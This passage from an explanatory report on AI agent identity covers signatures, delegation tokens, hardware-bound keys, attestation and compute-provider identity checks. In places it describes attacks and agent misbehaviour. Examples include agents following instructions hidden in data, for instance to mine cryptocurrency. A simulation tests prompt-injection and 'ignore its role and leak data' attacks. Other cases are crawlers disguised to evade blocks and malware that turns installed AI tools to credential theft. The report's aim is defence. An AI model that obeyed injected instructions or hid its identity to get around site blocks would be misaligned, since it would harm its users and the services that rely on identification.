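| What happens when the operator changes machines | Nothing | The operator must update the list, and platforms must reload it | Nothing |
| What it costs the operator | Nothing | A lot, if it buys its own addresses | A key pair and a file on a website |
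| How a platform tells one operator's agents apart | By unverified names | Only if they use separate addresses | By separate keys and directories |

Address lists work least well for operators that rent machines. The cloud provider owns the addresses, and the operator republishes some of them as its own, often with nothing to show which customer is using them. A list also covers only the products the operator chose to include, so OpenAI's lists might not have helped the moderator of DSEwiki.

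Requests from an agent that gives its name but can't prove it are more likely to fail. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray visited 4,705 popular websites with requests that differed only in the user-agent string (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). Requests under the name of OpenAI's page fetcher, ChatGPT-User, failed on 21% of the sites that accepted Chrome, compared with 5.7% for an unknown bot and 0.5% for Firefox.

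The group then used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that had refused the group's imitation of it. The fetcher retrieved 77% of them. The fetcher itself refused to open another 14%, and websites blocked only 2%. Many sites therefore seem to object more to unproven claims of identity than to Anthropic's agent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that signatures would give every operator the kind of access that Anthropic's fetcher has. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The fetcher stood out mainly because of its address, which is on Anthropic's published list. In the experiments by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT's agent signed its requests, but Cloudflare's Turnstile check still stopped it. A signature improves an agent's access only if the website has a rule that takes it into account.

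### Where the standard stands

RFC 9421 is finished, but Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for it. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group planned to submit the protocol for approval in April 2026 and a guide to running it in August. In September, Meunier and Major's text was still on its first version as an official working group draft. That version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

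The delay probably has much to do with the group's first meeting, in Montréal in November 2025. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), several participants wanted to know what problem the protocol was meant to solve. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss that question, and conceded that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter. According to a later IETF presentation, *WebBotAuth Charter*, the group lacked a clear view of its scope and decided to write down its requirements first.

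Companies have implemented earlier drafts, so their versions don't always match. The newest draft, from September, requires agents to label the address in the `Signature-Agent` header, as in the example above. In its guide, last updated in August, Cloudflare tells operators to send the address without a label and warns that the labelled form will fail. An operator that followed the September draft would therefore have failed Cloudflare's check as the guide described it.

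### Who signs and who checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven of the 30 had stable user-agent strings and published IP addresses. Six used user-agent strings like Chrome's and home or local IP addresses, which made their requests look like they came from people.

By August 2026, Amazon's service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, was also signing requests by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. This may matter more than the addition of a single agent, because companies that build agents on AgentCore don't have to set up signing themselves. Lumar lists Cloudflare, Akamai and the web host Vercel as checking signatures, but still considers the protocol niche on the open web. Wang and colleagues give Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use, Skyvern and OpenAI's Atlas as examples of browsing agents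 that don't take part, though OpenAI does sign requests from another of its products.

These product counts are a poor measure of how much agent traffic is signed, because a single large operator could account for most of it.

Cloudflare has the best-documented scheme for using signatures. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced "signed agents", a category for agents that act for many users, such as those that work through rented browsers. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* describes the broader programme that now includes this category. An operator submits its key directory for review. It must identify its agent reliably, with a signature, a list of IP addresses or a check of the IP address's registered name. It must also behave well, which includes obeying websites' crawling instructions and keeping to a reasonable request rate.

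Cloudflare labels each verified agent as "direct" if only its operator can send requests through it, or as an "intermediary" if many users can. A website may trust an intermediary without trusting everyone who uses it. Cloudflare is experimenting with an extra header that identifies another party behind a request, and several proposals for agent credentials are also meant to do this.

### How a model hub could use signatures

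The working group is designing the protocol for websites that mainly serve people, and its charter excludes APIs, which carry most of a model hub's automated traffic. A hub could technically check the same three headers on API requests, but it would have to write its own rules for them.

A hub knows from the access token which account a request belongs to. The signature would also identify whose agent is using the account, as long as the operator runs the agent on its own machines. It would help less with a program like Claude Code on a developer's laptop. Anthropic couldn't safely put its private key on every customer's computer, and if each developer used their own key, the signature would identify only the developer.

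#### A quota for each operator

Suppose 300 people with free accounts on Hugging Face use the same company's cloud agent. Their separate allowances add up to 300,000 API requests every five minutes. If the agent signs its requests, Hugging Face could keep each person's allowance and also cap the operator's total at, say, 100,000. It would still need the personal limits, because without them one heavy user could use up the shared quota, as trial accounts did with GitLab's quota for Claude.

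Hugging Face could also give known operators a reason to sign by offering them a larger allowance than they get now. Unknown signers should get no more than the ordinary allowance, because an operator can abandon one address and start again at another, as Meunier and Major acknowledge. Every subdomain of a website can also have its own key directory, so someone with a single domain could create thousands of signing identities almost for free. Hugging Face would therefore have to count all of a domain's subdomains together.

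#### A contact for complaints

A verified signature leads to a website that the operator controls, or at least one where it can publish a file. The moderator of DSEwiki had no such lead. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, would let operators publish a standard description of each agent, including its purpose and expected request rate. A hub could compare an agent's traffic with that rate and write to the operator when the two differ.

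An agent can work through a browser that another company rents out. Each company can then add its own signature to the request, and the browser company's signature can cover the agent's. The signatures show the hub that the request passed through both companies, but they don't show that the agent's operator authorised what the browser did.

#### Cutting off an agent

The hub can refuse an operator's requests without waiting for the operator to withdraw a key. But blocking everything that a company like OpenAI signs would also shut out thousands of people whose agents had done nothing wrong. The hub can instead block only the requests that an operator signs for a particular account. The account's owner could then still sign in personally, and other users could keep using the agent. Meunier and Major recommend that operators use separate keys and directories for separate agents, which would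 let a hub block one faulty product without blocking the others.

Cloudflare's policy has a stronger penalty for organisations that repeatedly break the rules, for instance by failing to identify their agents consistently. Cloudflare may withdraw verified status from all their bots. This discourages a company from running a disguised agent alongside a well-behaved signed one, if Cloudflare can trace the disguised agent to the company.

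### Perplexity and the agents that don't sign

The main objection to Web Bot Auth is that operators can choose not to use it. Perplexity has been in two disputes over agents that allegedly didn't identify themselves.

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around websites' instructions not to crawl them. Perplexity disputed this. Chen and colleagues measured how much a blocked crawler's operator can gain by giving it the name of an ordinary browser, as Perplexity allegedly did. When their test client sent requests from a university network under the name of an AI agent, it would have avoided 61% of the refusals by calling itself Chrome instead.

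Signatures wouldn't have settled that dispute. Perplexity could sign every request from its declared crawler and still send others unsigned, and an unsigned request doesn't identify its sender. An innocent company also couldn't use its signatures to prove that someone else's unsigned traffic isn't its own. Cloudflare had to rely on other evidence to identify the sender, and a model hub would too.

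#### Amazon's suit over Comet

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be allowed to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of hiding when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop when asked.

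Perplexity argues that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user. The customer has signed in to an Amazon account and asked the assistant to buy something. On this view, the assistant is a tool like the browser, and Amazon has no more right to exclude it than to exclude Firefox. Perplexity also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools and keep showing people advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

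Amazon replies that it owns the store, so a customer can't authorise another company to enter it. A federal district court thought this argument would probably succeed, and on 9 March 2026 it granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found Perplexity's access unauthorised whether or not the customers had agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order later that month, before it took effect.

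On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. It held that Perplexity, through its agent, does not itself "access" Amazon's computers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The reasoning draws on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court's description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The connection to Amazon therefore comes from the user's machine.

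Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and left open whether companies could be liable for such agents in other ways. The ruling concerned the injunction, so it didn't end Amazon's suit, and it didn't require Amazon to serve the assistant if Amazon can recognise it.

The ruling would apply most easily to agents that run on a customer's own computer, such as a coding agent that downloads models from a hub. It is less clear how a court would treat OpenAI's Dots, whose browsers run on OpenAI's machines.

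Comet's assistant could have identified itself while still using its user's access. Perplexity apparently refused because Amazon would have used the information to block it. A better signature protocol can't remove the incentive to stay anonymous, because it would only make the block more accurate. Platforms that want agents to sign their requests have to offer something in return. A model hub can do this more easily than Amazon, since it mostly welcomes agents and can give signed ones larger quotas.

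### A signature doesn't show intent

Castle couldn't tell from the signature of OpenAI's agent whether the agent had permission for what it was doing. Meunier and Major point out that a valid signature also doesn't establish who runs an agent or whether it is harmless. Xu and Li (2026) observe in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a fixed script can use an authenticated agent identity too, so a valid signature doesn't establish that the client is an agent.

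At the Montréal meeting, Alissa Cooper asked whether websites care who a bot is or only use its identity as a stand-in for how it behaves. She thought identity was a poor stand-in. A reputable company can release an agent that floods a hub with requests, while an unknown student's agent may cause no trouble. An agent's signatures also remain valid when it follows hostile instructions hidden in a web page.

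The usual reply is that a stable identity lets a platform judge an operator by its record. A year of polite requests under the same address is far better evidence than a single one, and one serious incident can count against everything the operator signs later. At the meeting, John Levine compared this with email, whose reputation systems are imperfect but have had three decades to develop. The IETF group's charter excludes reputation and any standard vocabulary for what bots intend to do.

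The reply is convincing for crawlers, which do the same job every day. It is less convincing for an agent that takes a new task from a different user every few minutes, because the operator's record then averages the behavior of many people. A hub would do better to keep a record for each account as well, and to limit risky actions no matter who signs the request.

### Whether signing creates gatekeepers

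Another objection is that Web Bot Auth could let a few network companies decide which agents may use the web. Nemethi (2025) accepts in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* that signing each request solves a real problem, but argues that the design lets Cloudflare both decide which agents get access and control how they get it, which benefits its own business.

Cloudflare is large enough for this to matter. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind its network and that nearly 80% of leading AI companies are its customers. Chen and colleagues found that Cloudflare and Akamai together served 49% of the websites they measured but accounted for 75% of the refusals of AI agents. Many website owners probably accepted these blocks as a default setting, though some may have chosen them.

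Others worry about smaller operators. Daniel Gillmor warned in Montréal that the overall effect might be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers", since disguised bots would continue as before. He gave the example of a consumer organisation that wants to check the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If its bot has to identify itself, a shop can show it different prices. Chen and colleagues found that websites rarely treat agents this way, but a major news publisher did send AI agents a page with a bank's sponsored text that it didn't show to people.

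Supporters reply that the protocol is open. A website can download an operator's key and check the signature without involving Cloudflare, and an operator can publish a key without asking anyone. Publishing a key is cheaper than buying a block of addresses, so it should help small operators most. Meunier said at the meeting that fair access for bots was one of his aims. The charter also commits the group to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks". The IETF (2026) put a separate proposal for anonymous bot authentication on the agenda for its July meeting.

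The reply is right about the protocol but doesn't fully answer the objection, because checking a signature and accepting an agent are separate decisions. An operator has to fill in a form and pass a review before Cloudflare accepts its signatures on its network. Cloudflare's test page returns an error for a correctly formed signature if Cloudflare doesn't recognize the key. An operator that Cloudflare rejects can still prove who it is, but that won't help it on the many websites that leave the decision to Cloudflare.

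A model hub can avoid this dependence by checking signatures on its own servers. It could then accept an agent from a small university lab that had never applied to Cloudflare. But it would have to keep its own list of trusted operators and handle appeals from those it turned away. If the hub uses Cloudflare to filter its traffic, it would also have to make sure Cloudflare didn't block the lab's agent first.

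## Proposals for agent identity and attestation

A Web Bot Auth signature shows whose key signed a request, but not which user the agent is working for, which model is choosing its actions, or what the user has allowed it to do. Researchers and standards groups have proposed credentials that would supply this information, but most proposals are still designs, drafts or prototypes.

Suppose a developer, Mira, asks her coding agent to train a small weather model, and the agent asks a serverless GPU provider to start ten machines for two hours. Today the agent would probably send Mira's API key. The provider couldn't tell from the key whether Mira knew about the request, or whether it came from her agent, a script or a thief. Anyone who found a leaked key could start as many machines as her account allows until she revoked it.

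### IDs for individual agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, which for a chatbot means roughly each chat session. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to find that plane's history. The company running the agent would issue the ID and attach information such as documentation of the system, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or were created by it.

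The links between IDs are useful when an agent divides its work. In one of the group's scenarios, an agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies and has them make scam phone calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that ordinary access tokens issued through OAuth, the standard that lets one app use a person's account at another, can't link an agent's activity across services or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them.

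A service also has to be able to check the ID. Encrypted connections prevent outsiders from altering an ID in transit, and digital signatures let the service detect an invented one. The service also needs proof that the ID belongs to the agent sending the request, because someone could attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Much of the later work tries to provide this proof.

Chan and colleagues recommended only limited trials. They thought services should still admit agents without an ID, though perhaps with lower rate limits. For example, Mira's GPU provider could let an unidentified agent start two machines and an identified one start ten.

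*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) suggests a simpler method, in which agents use standard request headers to declare who they are, whom they represent and what they intend to do. These headers would be easy to adopt but, like the user-agent string, would help mainly with honest clients.

### Delegation from a user to an agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for users to give agents limited permissions that a service can verify. The proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, and uses three tokens. An identity provider, such as the company behind the sign-in button, issues the first, which identifies the user. The second describes the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent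 may do.

Mira's delegation token might contain the following, in simplified form:

```
User:       Mira (hash of her ID token)
Agent:      weather-trainer-7 (hash of its ID token)
Service:    gpu.example
Allowed:    start up to 10 machines in project "rainfall"
Forbidden:  read stored passwords and keys
Expires:    in 2 hours
Signature:  Mira's
```

The GPU provider checks Mira's signature and confirms that the two hashes match valid ID tokens. It then starts the ten machines but would refuse an eleventh.

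Few users would want to write such rules themselves. South and colleagues suggest that Mira describe the limits in ordinary language, have a language model turn them into precise rules, and review the result. They recommend basing the rules on resources, such as folders or machines, because rules about tasks are harder to enforce. The provider can easily count Mira's machines but would struggle to tell whether they are training a weather model.

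*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) specifies a similar system in more detail. After the user approves, an authorization server issues a token that identifies the agent's provider, its model, the particular instance and the person who delegated the work. If the agent passes work to another agent, the token can list each handoff with its time and the permissions granted. The service receiving the token must check that the recipient of each handoff made the next one, and that no one granted more permissions than they had.

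Under these rules, Mira's agent could let a sub-agent start two machines but couldn't let it read her stored passwords. The provider would also have to count all the sub-agents' machines against Mira's original limit, because comparing each step with the one before doesn't control the total. If the agent allowed ten sub-agents to start ten machines each, together they could start 100, even though none would have more permission than the agent itself.

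Longer chains of delegation are harder to check, especially when they cross several companies. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain trace permission back to the person who first gave it. Services also have no common vocabulary for permissions. Permission to "run jobs" might include access to stored passwords at one GPU provider but not at another.

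Standards bodies are working on parts of this. An IETF draft called AIMS combines several existing standards for identifying agents. According to Otsuka and colleagues, in April it was an individual submission whose security section still read "TODO Security". It has since become a working group document. NIST, the American standards agency, is publishing a series on agent identity that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

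If Mira's delegation token works for anyone who presents it, a thief can run ten machines until it expires, which limits the loss to 20 machine-hours. Losing an API key for the whole account would be much worse. The provider can reduce the risk by requiring the agent to sign each request with a private key tied to the token. A token copied from a log is then useless by itself. But if the agent keeps the private key in a file on Mira's laptop, malware that steals the token can probably steal the key too.

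### Keys that stay in the hardware

In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes keeping an agent's private keys in a security chip that signs with them but never reveals them. The design borrows from passkeys, which people use to sign in with a fingerprint or PIN instead of a password. A person must approve each use of a passkey, so an agent can't use one on its own. In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator manages the keys, and the agent must request signatures from it.

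The design should prevent attacks like one in 2025, in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware used AI tools already installed on the machines to search for credentials. If the credentials had been keys in security chips, the malware could not have copied them.

To set this up, Mira's authenticator creates a key that the agent will use only with the GPU provider, and sends her phone a plain-language summary of what the agent may do with it. She uses her own passkey to sign these terms, which Ganesan calls a mandate. The provider stores the mandate and the public half of the agent's key.

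When the agent asks for ten machines, the provider replies with a random challenge. The authenticator checks that the mandate allows the request, then signs the request, the challenge and a counter that goes up with every signature. The provider checks the signature, the challenge and the mandate. If the counter hasn't gone up, someone may have cloned the key, so the provider revokes it.

The mandate could also require Mira's approval for more than five machines. Her phone would then show her the specific request, and her signature would approve it only once, so nobody could reuse it for another ten machines. Ganesan and South et al. both worry that people who receive too many such prompts will approve them without reading them.

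The design also protects against fake websites. The software that launches the agent takes the site's address from the live connection, so the agent can't choose which site a signature is for. If a web page tricks the agent into contacting an imitation of the GPU provider's site, the authenticator has no key for that address.

An attacker who takes over Mira's laptop may still be able to use the key there. The authenticator should refuse to sign for programs it didn't launch, but it enforces this in software, which an attacker with administrator rights can get around.

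Ganesan hasn't built the full system or measured how well it works. The paper's claims about past attacks, including the one on Nx, are judgements based on the design.

### Remote attestation

A hardware-bound key can show which machine sent a request, but not necessarily what software the machine is running. Remote attestation can provide evidence of the software. A security chip or processor calculates a hash of the software as it loads, then signs a report containing the hash. The GPU provider, or a verification service it trusts, checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and compares the hash with a list of approved software. The report includes a random number chosen by the provider, so an old report can't be reused.

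The strongest version of attestation uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program even from the owner of the machine. If Mira ran her agent in such an environment at a cloud company, the provider would have good evidence that the agent was an unmodified copy of an approved version. The provider would still need her delegation or mandate, because the attestation report doesn't include what she has permitted.

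Hardware makers use different report formats, so Ganesan proposes converting them into four levels of assurance.

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | Software holds the keys |
| 1 | The operating system protects the keys, or a cloud service vouches for the program |
| 2 | A security chip holds the keys |
| 3 | A trusted execution environment also isolates and measures the agent's code |

A developer's laptop would typically reach level 2. A provider could require level 2 for ten machines and level 3 for several hundred without having to understand every chip.

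Maintaining the list of approved software could take a lot of work, because the provider would have to add the hash of each new release of each popular agent. If Mira modified an open-source agent for her own use, her version wouldn't be on the list.

Attestation also shows only what software is running, which gives little indication of what the agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a trusted execution environment will still run an agent that is following an attacker's hidden instructions. The attestation report may not cover the language model either. If Mira's agent queries a model on another company's servers, the report covers only the program on her side.

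An old attestation report is of little use to a thief, who may be able to get a new one instead. Anyone who rents suitable hardware and runs the same approved agent can get a genuine report, so a provider shouldn't treat attestation as proof of the customer's identity.

Companies have begun to sell or deploy parts of these designs. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software controls on an agent with optional hardware monitoring. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block gives its programs short-lived credentials, issuing each one only after checking properties of the program requesting it.

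The table shows how each design would handle Mira's request.

| | Delegation | Hardware-bound key | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the evidence | Mira, or an authorization server after she approves | The chip creates the key, and Mira signs the mandate | A chip or processor signs a report |
| Who checks it | The GPU provider, relying on Mira's identity provider | The GPU provider | The GPU provider or a verification service |
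| What it proves | Mira allowed this agent to start ten machines | The request came through a key on her device and is within her mandate | Approved software is running in a certain environment |
| What a thief can do | Start ten machines until the token expires, unless it also requires a key | Nothing with copied files, but an attacker on the laptop may get requests signed | Nothing with an old report, but anyone can run the same software and get a new one |

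### A simulation with 14 attacks

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such checks, a simulation of eight organisations in which AI agents run offices such as admissions and financial aid. For each request, the simulation checks the key and certificate, whether the agent handling it has the approved model, tools and standing instructions, and whether the action is allowed.

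The attack tests used two of the organisations. Nguyen and Husain tried each attack with five wordings on five language models, three times each, for up to 75 trials per attack. Five language models then judged whether the attack had failed. Some attacks failed even without any checks, because the agent refused to cooperate.

| Attack | Check meant to stop it | Stopped without checks | Stopped with all checks |
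|---|---|---:|---:|
| Outsider without credentials | Key | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an unrecognised authority | Certificate | 53% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation | Certificate | 37% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | Certificate | 54% | 100%* |
| Authority vouching for another organisation's agent | Certificate | 75% | 100%* |
| Swapped language model | Software | 0% | 100% |
| Replaced tool | Software | 79% | 100% |
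| Altered standing instructions | Software | 27% | 100%* |
| Repeated transaction | Permissions | 15% | 75% |
| Unauthorised change to another organisation's records | Permissions | 15% | 71% |
| Bulk export by an insider | Permissions, in part | 96% | 81% |
| Agent told to ignore its role and leak data | None | 44% | 67% |
| Instructions hidden in data | None | 51% | 52% |
| Private data combined from two offices | Logging only | 31% | 32% |

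The asterisks mark results that Nguyen and Husain measured when they added the relevant check but did not measure again with all the checks on. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. Among the 11 attacks they tested at every stage, it rose from 40% to 80%. For attacks that no check targets, they treat swings of 10 to 25 percentage points as noise, including the apparent fall for bulk exports.

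The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because nobody in the simulation tried to falsify the checking program's input. Without such tampering, a program that compares the running model with the approved one will detect every swap. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released for real use, the calling agent's own host reports what the agent is running, so a compromised host could send a false report. Hardware attestation might prevent this, but they haven't built it.

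The simulation also didn't test a stolen private key. The attack that the paper calls "stolen certificate" used a certificate that no recognised authority had signed. An attacker with a stolen private key could present a genuine certificate and sign requests correctly, which Nguyen and Husain say their system can't detect.

The checks had little effect on performance. Agents completed 91% of normal tasks without them and 92% with them. Together, the checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop, so a platform receiving 1,000 requests a second would need about a sixth of one processor core to run them. But Nguyen and Husain didn't test their system under heavy load, and Otsuka and colleagues list the overhead of verification at large scale as an open problem.

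### Proving that a model is taking part

Mira's GPU provider might also want to know whether a language model is involved. Xu and Li designed a test for services that want to admit agents but keep out simple scripts. The service generates a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, full of irrelevant figures, and asks a question about it. In one example, the question is which of two receptors in a drug-screening report had the higher value on a certain measure.

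Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens per question. Two simple scripts got 21% and 4% right. If the service allowed repeated attempts and each had an independent 21% chance, the better script would get in at least once in ten attempts about 91% of the time.

An operator could also have a model answer one question and then let a script make the requests. If one correct answer allows 1,000 requests, this uses fewer than two tokens per request. Asking questions more often would increase token use for these operators, but also for every honest agent.

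Xu and Li also tried to tell people, scripts and agents apart by their behaviour on a shopping site. Four classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average, and when they were wrong, they always confused scripts with agents. The test data included only 24 visits by four people, too few to estimate the rate of false alarms.

Neither test would help Mira's provider much, because it has little reason to prefer an agent to a script. A customer whose script starts ten machines every night may be one of its best. The question test would be more useful for a service meant only for agents, such as Kaggle's exam.

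### Proving that a person is present

Other proposals aim to let people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer first checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives them one. Chan and colleagues note that such a proof identifies a unique human but doesn't identify an AI system.

Requiring account holders to prove that they are people suits a social network that wants to keep out fake people. South and colleagues suggest that such a site could still admit agents if each one has permission from a verified person. The requirement suits a GPU provider less well, because much of the work there runs when nobody is present. A customer could prove that she is a person when she opens her account, but the provider would learn nothing from that about a request her agent sends overnight. If the proof hides her name, it also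 gives the provider no one to contact when something goes wrong.

Proof of personhood could still help with free accounts. An operator who wanted hundreds of Kaggle accounts would need hundreds of people willing to lend their credentials, and finding them would probably be harder than buying phone numbers. But a limit of one account per person would also affect developers who keep separate accounts for work and personal projects.

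### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

The exposed tokens that OpenAI's agents used at Hugging Face were valid. Hardware-bound keys would have been the most direct fix, because the token owners would have had no reusable secret to publish by accident. Delegation would have limited the damage, because a token that could only read one dataset could not have created a repository, and many of the tokens might have expired before the agents found them.

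These benefits depend on Hugging Face refusing ordinary tokens, at least for risky actions. If it accepted both kinds of credential, an attacker would look for the weaker one. Many services that agents use are far from ready for such a change. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. It found that 53% relied on long-lived keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

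An attacker can also take over an agent without stealing anything. Suppose the description of a weather dataset contains hidden instructions, and Mira's agent follows them and starts ten machines to mine cryptocurrency. The provider sees a valid delegation, a key on Mira's laptop and an approved program. The delegation still limits the loss to ten machines for two hours, but the provider has to watch what the machines are doing to catch the mining.

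Otsuka and colleagues call this an identity integrity gap. The gap also includes copied agents, since one credential may serve hundreds of copies unless something ties it to a particular machine. They argue that an agent should lose its credentials if it behaves unusually. One standard already lets an identity provider tell other services immediately that it has revoked a credential, but deciding what counts as unusual behaviour is harder.

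The other four gaps they identify are in checking what an agent intends, tracing permission through several agents, monitoring agents without driving honest ones away, and keeping the cost of verification down. They don't think engineering alone can close these gaps.

### Privacy and the burden on small developers

An ID that stays the same everywhere would help platforms compare what they know about an agent, but it would also help them track its user. Chan and colleagues compare this tracking to how cookies follow people across websites. The times and details of an agent's actions might reveal who is using it, even without a name. Nagabhushanaradhya warns that a record of delegation can expose how a company organises its work. Hardware reports can also link a user's activity across services, which is one reason Ganesan would send only the assurance level.

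Flanagan (2026) raised the same concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* after an IETF meeting in San Francisco, asking why anyone wants to identify agents and what identification means for the people they act for. Mira's GPU provider needs to know that the account holder allowed the request and will pay for it, but not which other services her agent uses.

The provider could therefore accept an ID that Mira's agent uses nowhere else. South and colleagues describe credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs. But with separate IDs, two platforms investigating the same agent couldn't match their records without help from whoever issued the IDs. Otsuka and colleagues found no system that gives investigators useful records across services and also keeps anyone from using those records to track people.

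Small developers may have trouble getting these credentials. Chan and colleagues expected AI companies to issue IDs for the agents they run, but someone who runs an open-source agent has no such company to issue one. If services required IDs, that person might have to switch to a large company's agent. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections.

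Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict rules can favour wealthy organisations over trustworthy ones. Employees may also move agents that lack approved credentials to unmonitored services. Larger organisations aren't well prepared either. In a survey the group cites, only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

A GPU provider can reduce this burden by asking for stronger evidence only when a request carries more risk. It might require an ordinary API key for two machines, a delegation token for ten, and a hardware-bound key for several hundred. A student could then run a small experiment without setting up anything new, and anyone who stole the student's key could start only two machines.

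## Identity checks on customers who rent computing power

A GPU provider with Mira's signed mandate knows what she allowed her agent to do, but it may not know who Mira is. The provider could verify her legal identity with a know-your-customer check, which banks use to make it harder to move money under a false name. For business accounts, American banks also have to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The details are unsettled even in banking. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal to change how often banks collect this information.

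Cloud companies usually ask new customers for little information. In a 2021 consultation, they told the US Commerce Department that they collected no standard set of data before opening an account, though most asked for an email address and a payment method.

### Why governments look to cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that companies that rent out computing power are well placed to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Developers of large models need many specialised chips and often rent them, so the provider already has a contract with the developer and measures its computing use. The paper suggests that providers could secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. A provider can't measure a customer's legal identity the way it measures computing use, so it has to ask the customer for it.

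*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a know-your-customer scheme for the United States. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers, but only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time. The threshold is meant to spare customers who aren't developing the most advanced models, but it would also exempt agents like OpenAI's in July, which needed little computing power from the container on Modal.

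### What the 2024 proposal would have required

On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed identity checks with no threshold. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign attackers rent American servers, abandon them after an attack and quickly rent others. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are.

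The proposal applied to American providers of "infrastructure as a service", which means processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, includes free trials. The definition would almost certainly have covered Modal, and probably notebook hosts too, since their users can run any code they write. It is less clear whether it would have covered model hubs. Storing files might not have been enough, but Hugging Face also rents out processors.

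Providers would have had to check only foreign customers. The table shows the main duties.

| Step | What the provider would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Collect | Get the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and places of use, plus the IP address and time of each access. For a company, also identify anyone who controls it or owns at least 25%. |
| Verify | Check documents or other evidence before opening the account, and have a procedure for refusing, restricting or monitoring customers it can't verify. |
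| Keep | Store the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. |
| Report | Certify its checks to the Commerce Department every year, and say how many foreign customers remain unverified. |

Providers would also have had 15 days to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included the estimated number of calculations, the dates, the type of chip and the security of the finished model.

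Foreign resellers would have had to make the same identity checks. If a provider knew that a reseller hadn't fixed a failure, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Anthropic's experience with resellers shows why resellers' checks matter, since checking only the reseller would leave all its customers unidentified.

Under the proposal, a provider could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran a programme to detect abuse. The provider would have had to look for a list of warning signs, such as unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim, and respond to them, for instance by contacting the customer or suspending the account. The exemption would probably have done more about agents than the main rule, because it concerns what an account does. A provider with such a programme might notice odd connections like those from the container on Modal.

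### Objections, and where the proposal stands

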